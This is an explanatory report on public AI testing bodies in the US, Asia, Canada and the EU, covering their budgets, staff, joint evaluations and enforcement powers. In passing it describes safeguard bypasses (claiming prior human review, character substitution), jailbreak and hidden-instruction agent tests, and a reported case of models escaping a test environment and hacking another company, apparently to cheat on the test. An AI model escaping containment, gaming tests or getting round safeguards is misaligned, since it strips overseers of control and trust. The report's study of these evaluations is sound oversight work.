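The other advantage of NIST is that it can't fine companies or block their products, so they risk less by showing it an unreleased model. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may trust NIST's work, but it may also prefer a tester that can't punish it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the centre's duties, and that more funding might not give it the authority to carry them out.

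NIST's methods also take time. NIST announced its uplift draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and gave the public until 22 February 2027 to comment, so it must wait 90 days before it can begin to settle a final version. But public comment exposes mistakes and gives companies a say, which probably makes them more willing to follow the result.

### Money and staff

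The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November. NIST (2026) put CAISI's funding at $11 million in its June budget slides, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million. These figures may cover different years or funding sources, but all are much smaller than AISI's budget.

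CAISI's funding is also small compared with its work. IFP estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to put the centre into law, thought it probably needed close to $100 million.

The administration's budget request for the 2027 financial year would raise CAISI's funding to $28 million, still about a third of AISI's. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from about $844 million to $729 million. CAISI could therefore gain funding while NIST loses some of the scientists whose expertise is a reason for keeping the centre there.

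The centre's home page doesn't give a staff number, and the Associated Press calls the centre "tiny". At a rough estimate of $250,000 a year for each technical employee, including benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people, a fifth as many as AISI has, and leave nothing for computing. The centre can get more from its budget by borrowing people, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers as well as applicants for federal jobs.

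Pay is a harder problem, as it is for AISI. Collin Burns agreed to become CAISI's director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. He had given up equity in Anthropic and moved across the country to take it, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

### The voluntary testing agreements

Like AISI, the centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had recently renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureWorld concludes that every major American developer now takes part, although its list does not include Meta.

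By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. That is roughly two a month since the August 2024 agreements, a respectable pace for a small team. Developers sometimes supplied versions of their models with weaker safeguards, a kind of access that AISI also argues for.

The centre's earlier work with Anthropic helped the company fix two weaknesses in its model's safeguards. Testers found that they could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Substitution can work because a filter may look for certain words and miss an altered spelling that the model still understands.

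A count of 40 assessments does not show how many led to changes like these. Some may have been long investigations and others quick checks of a new version. SecureWorld argues that the centre's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, and warns that voluntary arrangements tend to reflect the interests of the companies that join them.

The agreements were also a change of policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) contrasts them with the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The likely cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic had given it to only about 40 organisations. The former official who warned in 2025 about losing sight of powerful models seems to have been right, because within 15 months the administration wanted more of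 the access that the Safety Institute had begun to negotiate.

### Three directors in four months

Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knew first-hand how developers build and test models. Accounts differ on how he lost the job. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the hiring process, which would mean he never really started. Mitchell's article first said that he would leave CAISI, but the outlet later corrected it.

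The Washington Post gave a different account, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. The Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. SecureWorld says he was four days into the job. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk.

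The Post's explanation is more convincing. The Commerce Department gave no reason for changing its mind about someone it had just chosen, while the dispute with Anthropic is an obvious one. If the Post is right, Commerce appointed a director without making sure the White House would accept him. The episode could also make recruitment harder, since the people who best understand frontier models often come from the few companies that build them. A candidate from any of those companies now has to consider whether the government might fall out with their former employer.

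His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements, and resigned in July after about three months. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* says the Commerce Department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*). That is possible, but the department's April statement called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning a time limit.

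Arvind Raman then became acting director. He had become director of NIST only on 30 June, so he was still learning to run that agency too. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant on 8 November.

CAISI continued its technical work without a permanent director, publishing its guidance on incidents and its draft on uplift. But its standing inside government may have suffered. PYMNTS notes that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities. The omission is odd because CAISI has its own cyber team, though a permanent director might not have prevented it.

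### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, around the time Burns lost his job. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce.

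The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported in November that officials had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The report does not establish that the centre has formally left the Commerce Department, and CAISSI's draft of 24 November still came out through NIST, which is part of that department.

Critics fear that political officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to lead such work. The danger is real, but being in the Commerce Department had not protected CAISI from political influence. If the Post's account is correct, the White House had already removed a director. In June, administration officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according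 to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Others think that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. It was absent from Gold Eagle, so it could plausibly gain better access to decisions, which could also make it less dependent on a single patron. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed Lutnick first among the people running AI policy. By October, Trump had named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate AI policy and had created a Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported the force's creation after Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies.

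The argument that the move would bring the centre more money is weaker, because Kratsios had already supported more resources for CAISI at a congressional hearing in January, and the request for $28 million came months before the reported move. Congress decides whether to grant the request, and its members had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models. The centre may find it harder to win the money if it answers to the White House and shows Congress less of its work.

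## What do the smaller national institutes add?

Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and France all have a national AI institute, but none closely resembles AISI. Some are laboratories, while others are arrangements between ministries, universities and existing research bodies. They have contributed mainly to methods of testing, especially in languages other than English, and have worked mostly with models that were already public.

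### Hosts and agendas

| Country | Host | Staff or money | How it gets research done | Main technical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency | 31 staff in 2025, some on loan | Coordinates ministries and public research bodies; runs some tests | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre, from 2022 | In-house | Tests of models and agents in many languages |
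| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory | Six technical evaluators in 2026 | In-house, with some research funding | Model evaluations |
| Canada | The federal innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | Funds academics; directs projects at the National Research Council | Academic research; analysis of test results by language |
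| India | IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the IT ministry | Relies on partner institutions' staff | Distributes projects to universities | Tools for problems such as deepfakes |
| France | No single host; two government departments steer it | Relies on member bodies' staff | Coordinates existing public bodies | Evaluation methods and metrics |

Japan AISI brings together 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations, and its secretariat is inside IPA (Japan AISI, 2026). It isn't a regulator, but its broad membership makes it well placed to write guidance that the whole government can accept. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists evaluation methods and guides first among its activities.

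It is also small. Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that it had far less money and far fewer people than its British and American counterparts. Its 31 staff included people on loan from IPA and the research institute RIKEN, and its director was also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. A supplementary budget gave it 380 million yen, about £1.9 million at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, while the British AISI's initial budget was £100 million. The Japanese institute may have had other income, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

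The Japanese government wants to expand its AI safety institute (AISI). A draft plan in December 2025 called for doubling the institute's staff "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The Prime Minister has since spoken of a staff of about 200, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports. In its July 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) listed "Elevate AISI" under cooperation with South-East Asia and the Global South, so the institute has a diplomatic job as well as a technical one.

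Singapore's and South Korea's institutes are closer to ordinary laboratories. The university that hosts Singapore's institute works on trustworthy technology in general. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that the institute also has to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. This probably helps explain its interest in practical test software and Asian languages. South Korea's engineers test how a model's size or settings change its behaviour. At the Japanese and Korean institutes' first joint workshop, in October 2026, the Korean institute presented work on red-teaming models that handle more than text (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*).

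Canada splits its money between academics, who get grants through the research organisation CIFAR and choose many of their own questions, and the National Research Council, which does projects that the government directs. France created its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 without setting up a new legal body. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government team that studies digital platforms. France's contributions to joint tests have focused on whether measurements are sound, which is a testing laboratory's usual concern.

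India's government announced its institute later, in January 2025, with a small centre and a group of universities to do the research. In June 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) was still examining whether the country needed one. This design involves more researchers than one laboratory could, but a university project that ends with its grant is a poor substitute for a team that tests every new model.

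### Where the "first wave" no longer fits

The best-known early classification of AI safety institutes is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The paper grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers, and compared them with similar bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore.

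The British, American and Japanese institutes still lack regulatory powers, but they have less in common now. Britain and the United States have dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the American centre also promotes American industry. Japan's institute was always more of a coordinator than the other two. Singapore, which IAPS did not include in the first wave, has led more international testing than Japan.

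Newer institutes fit even less well. On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to set one up, but it will begin as a "virtual" body. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its scope as unsettled and makes a case for a GmbH, a private limited company, partly because of pay. Whether an institute runs models itself is now a better guide to what it can contribute than its founding date.

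### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. The members agreed to work together on safety research, testing methods, the interpretation of results, and the inclusion of countries at every stage of development, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea.

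In December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States had been its first chair, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name describes a narrower purpose, to improve the science of evaluation. That may be why the Trump administration stayed in the network, although NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

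The network published its first joint guidance in July 2026. It also gave individual members questions to write about, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on what to test first when money is short. France advised identifying the decision the test will inform, starting with a light test, and going deeper only if the early results justify it.

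### One model, three scores

In the network's first joint test, a rehearsal in autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first scored the model at 89.9%, while the American team got 96.4%. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the difference to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long they let the model reason. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%. About six in ten of the mistakes in its first result therefore came from the test rather than the model.

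On a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 82.7 with the American team's prompt, which gave detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. All three scores are valid, but the American score is closer to the model's best performance, and the other two are closer to what a user would get without special effort. A regulator comparing two models tested by different countries could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference between the models.

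### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025, with Japan as co-leader. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Another model judged every answer, and then people who knew the language checked it.

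On average, the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English. They did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The model that acted as judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Most often, this happened when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge responded only to the warning. For example, when given a prompt about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the tested model advised consulting a professional but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

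Local reviewers also caught a problem that a team would have missed if it had only translated the prompts. One prompt was meant to tempt the models into infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there.

### Agents and test settings

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led one on cyber-attacks. In Singapore's strand, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.

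*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports low average pass rates for the agents, about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Those rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because on some harmless tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't work the tools. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so most of the differences between languages mean little. The two judge models' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

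The South Korean and French teams each ran their own variations. The Korean team changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. The French team rewrote the judge's instructions so that it no longer had to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew.

In the cyber strand, British, Australian and EU teams studied settings more systematically, giving two open models 119 hacking exercises and changing one setting at a time.

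| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Limit raised from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens | Almost none; gains had levelled off before 1 million |
| Repetition | Up to 10 attempts at each task | Results became steadier up to about five attempts |
| Temperature | Values from 0.55 to 1.15 | High values hurt one model and barely affected the other |
| Prompt | Extra instructions to reason | No significant effect |
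| Tools | One of the two main tools removed | Slightly lower; agents found workarounds but used far more tokens |

The first result may not hold for stronger models. AISI has found elsewhere that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more computing power, so these two models were probably too weak to benefit. The exercise also turned up simple mistakes. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

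### Can a small institute produce research that others use?

Singapore's work on languages is a clear success. The third exercise reused the second's method and improved it, for instance by adding another judge and keeping the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that the human reviewers filled in. Singapore also added the second exercise's test data to Moonshot, its free testing software. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the NAAIMES network, mentions Moonshot and AISI's Inspect as sources of ready-made tests. It also refers evaluators to a testing guide from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology agency. IMDA ran a red-teaming challenge across Asian languages and cultures in late 2024, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes how data from the challenge helped to build new benchmarks.

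A mention in guidance that Singapore helped to write is weak evidence on its own, and part of the credit belongs to IMDA rather than the institute. The joint exercises are better evidence, because other governments spent their own researchers' time applying Singapore's method. This work required speakers of the languages, a careful procedure and a willingness to organise other people, but not access to an unreleased model.

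Not every partner gained the same experience. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises. Britain and Singapore ran models in all of them, but the published reports, which may leave some work out, show no model runs by Canada or Kenya. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, which Singapore then ran. The judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member. An institute that only translates and marks may not learn how to run the next test alone. By October 2026 the network had not published another exercise.

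The clear limit is timing, because the second exercise tested Gemma 2 more than seven months after its public release. The findings could help the model's users and the developers of later models but could not affect its launch. Early access alone would not solve this for an institute with very few people. South Korea's had six technical evaluators in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to a Korean newspaper report, 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The British number seems to cover all of AISI's staff, so the real gap is smaller, but AISI still has more than 100 technical staff. In June, South Korea became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Even if that leads to early access, six people could cover only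 a few of the risks AISI tests for in the week or two before a launch.

A small institute can also learn from a larger one. In October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed to share information about the risks of frontier models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Canada might then learn about a dangerous ability before the public does, but only if AISI has access to the model and is allowed to share its findings.

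## Can the EU AI Office staff its technical work, and what does its scientific panel do?

The AI Office has powers that AISI and CAISSI lack. It can require a developer to hand over documents or give it access to a model, and the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But only about 40 people work in the Office's safety unit, and they earn far less than their counterparts at the companies they supervise. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts and hired evaluators. By late November 2026, it appeared to have used its new powers only to ask for information.

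### What the Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which formally holds the enforcement powers. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models on sale before the rules applied have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

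WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What the Office's staff must produce |
|---|---|---|
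| Request documents and information (Article 91) | It needs them to assess compliance | Precise questions, and a judgement on whether the answers are complete |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | A decision that specifies the access and the deadline, then a test that can survive a challenge |
| Require changes (Article 93) | The provider needs to comply, or an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | Evidence of the problem and a measure that would address it |
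| Order interim measures | There is an urgent risk of serious damage | Evidence of the danger and of an apparent breach |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, and answers to the provider's defence |

Under Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only when its requests for information have not settled the matter. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel.

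Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to change the system while it runs. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer stop logging the tests, and it can set a minimum connection speed, since a developer could otherwise comply with the request but provide a connection too slow for a large test. AISI wants much of the same access but has to negotiate for it.

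Legal power also changes what the Office has to prove with its tests. AISI can simply tell a developer about a weakness it finds. To justify a fine, the Office has to show that the company broke a rule, and showing that its model is dangerous is not enough. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, but the Office measures 80%. The Office would first have to rule out differences in method, because the national institutes' joint tests showed that prompts alone can move a score by several points. It would then have to show that the developer's own assessment fell short of what the Act requires.

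The Commission must give the company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the file without redactions, but not the internal papers of the Commission or the panel. The Office's evaluators therefore have to keep records that a hostile expert could check. This process is probably slower than testing for a private briefing, and it requires lawyers as well as engineers.

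If the Commission finds an urgent risk of serious damage, it needs only an apparent breach to stop a model from going on the market while it investigates.

### How many people do the technical work

According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the office has more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. They work in six units, several of which promote AI instead of regulating it, such as the units for health and life science and for "AI for Societal Good".

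The Office seems to have grown more slowly than planned. When the Commission announced its structure in May 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that it would employ 140 people, about 80 of them still to be recruited. A year after its launch it had more than 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written around September 2025, gave the total as more than 125 and reported a plan to hire another 35 by the end of that year. The Commission's page still says "more than 125", although it mentions a political agreement of May 2026. Either most of the 35 were not hired, other staff left, or the Commission did not update the figure.

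The figures for the safety unit, which evaluates models, come from the press. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that it had 36 people in July. The New York Times reported about 40 in September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. On these figures, somewhat less than a third of the Office works on the safety of general-purpose models. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than twice as many technical staff as this unit has people.

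The number of technical staff at the Office is less clear. Transformer reported that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds in 2024. That would be about a fifth of the total, but some may have left, and the Office has probably hired others. The Commission employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents, each on fixed pay grades, but its page on the Office doesn't list how many of each work there.

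### Pay, nationality and delay

In 2025 the Office advertised jobs at salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other field but could not compete in AI. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to offer more to someone it badly wants, whereas AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service rates.

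Staff must also be EU citizens, which is a serious handicap because Europe has few specialists in this field and many of them work in the United States or Britain. AISI, by contrast, has told applicants that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought there was probably no formal quota for each country but an unspoken political wish for a balance among the 27 member states.

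Recruitment at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting, according to Risto Uuk. He leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies and wants the Office to have more staff. His account is plausible, since AISI had the same problem before it got its exemption from open competition. The AI Office does not appear to have a similar exemption.

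The AI Office has still attracted good people. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025, so the two bodies compete for the same small group of people.

The post of lead scientific adviser, who was supposed to lead the Office's scientific approach to general-purpose models, was especially hard to fill. Applications closed in December 2024. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission had received dozens of applications but still had nobody in the post in May 2025. Both that post and the post of head of the safety unit were still empty when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August.

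In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission not to choose one of its own officials as adviser. They argued that the adviser would influence hiring, and that strong scientists would not join an Office without a well-qualified leader. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has since appointed someone to support model testing and evaluation. The appointment came too late to help with the Office's early recruitment.

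### Workshops, reports and hired evaluators

The Office gets some of its technical ideas from workshops. In July 2026, it invited specialists to discuss a system for scoring the outside evaluators that developers use to test models with systemic risk. Evaluators would need relevant expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. People from 19 organisations took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. They suggested clarifications and ways to score financial and managerial independence. The Office published its response in October.

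The AI Office has planned another workshop for January 2027, on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a developer for an extended period and have nearly the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long such an evaluation should last, which internal systems evaluators should see, and whether a regulator should grade them. Applicants must submit a written proposal, and the Office will combine the proposals into one document for participants to comment on.

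This lets a small team learn what specialists think with few resources. But the Office particularly wants to hear from people who have done embedded evaluations or plan to. They know the most about the subject, but they also stand to gain from rules that favour their way of working. The Office therefore needs staff who can recognise a self-interested proposal.

It is not always clear who wrote the Office's reports. The Office presents the report on the July workshop as a statement of its own current views. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It compares that commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist. It reads like a study by outside researchers, but its catalogue entry names only DG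 CNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office.

The Commission can also pay outside experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, buy the work through public procurement, or choose experts through an open call, which may produce a standing list. Before appointing anyone, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months.

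That last check could cause difficulties because many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with developers. The European Commission does not ban them automatically, but the developer under investigation can object to an expert who is not independent. Applying the check strictly would leave the Commission with fewer experts to choose from, while applying it loosely would give the company an argument against the results.

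### Who sits on the scientific panel

Article 68 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a scientific panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be citizens of an EU country, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if suitable people apply.

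Applications to the scientific panel were open from June to September 2025, and the Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The announcement came more than eight months after applications closed and only two months before the Office's enforcement powers began.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, most of them academics. Eleven come from countries outside the main group, where the maximum is 12. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and members from the United States, Britain, China and Australia. The panel can therefore use some of the expertise that the citizenship rule keeps out of the Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is vice-chair.

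Panel members can't work for an AI provider. They also can't have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". A researcher whose employer tests models under an agreement with a developer might therefore qualify, depending on the terms. Members must declare their interests and those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

The panel is less independent of the Commission than of companies. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair after the members recommend candidates, and chooses who works on each task. A typical task has a rapporteur, who leads it, and two contributors.

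The pay rules also favour the AI Office's questions over the panel's own. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the Office has requested, and can reimburse travel. The rules provide no pay for work that members start themselves, which can include preparing a warning about a dangerous model. Some members will do such work unpaid because they care about the subject.

The panel can't demand information from a company directly. A rapporteur who needs it must get the support of at least a third of the members (20 people on a full panel). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office agrees, the Commission can send the request to the company, but only the rapporteur and contributors see the answer, and they must follow the Act's confidentiality rules.

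### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for having systemic risk.

1. Members prepare an alert, which they can do at any time without the Office asking. It has to identify the provider, set out the facts and give reasons.
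2. More than half of all the members must support it. On a panel of 60, that means 31 people, even if only 40 take part in the vote.
3. The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure system. It can later correct or withdraw the alert.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. If the Office asks for more information, it does not have to treat the alert as complete until the panel replies.
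5. The Office decides whether to request information, evaluate the model or require changes. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert.
6. Before it acts, the Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March about a model that seems to help people attack power grids. The Office asks a question on 10 March and gets the answer on 17 March. It then has until about the end of the month to decide whether to act. That is quick for a public body, but the deadline doesn't cover the evaluation itself, which could take much longer.

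The Office must consider an alert but need not agree with it. Still, an official who closed an alert that most of the panel had supported would need a good reason, because the alert would be embarrassing if the model later caused harm. The majority rule makes alerts more credible, but it may also delay them, since a few members who specialise in a risk have to persuade many who don't. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to late November 2026 do not mention any alerts.

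### The first enforcement requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. He says the Office had supervised companies very cooperatively until then.

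By then, a more urgent case had arisen. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. Anthropic also had incidents.

On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. Members discussed loss of control over models, whether people can still monitor how models behave, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. They then contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the Office asked each company about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the company had changed in its risk assessment, safety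 and security practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission also asked about claims that new models are harder to monitor.

These questions are sensible because asking about every breach could reveal incidents that never reached the press, and the Act allows fines for false or misleading answers. The panel contributed within weeks, without issuing a qualified alert. In this case, its informal influence on the Office's questions was more useful than its formal power.

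It is less certain that the law covers the escapes. The New York Times called them a murky area because, as Uuk notes, the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but her view is not a legal ruling. The Office may find it easier to examine whether the companies had adequate safeguards for models they already sold than to penalise them for what happened in a test.

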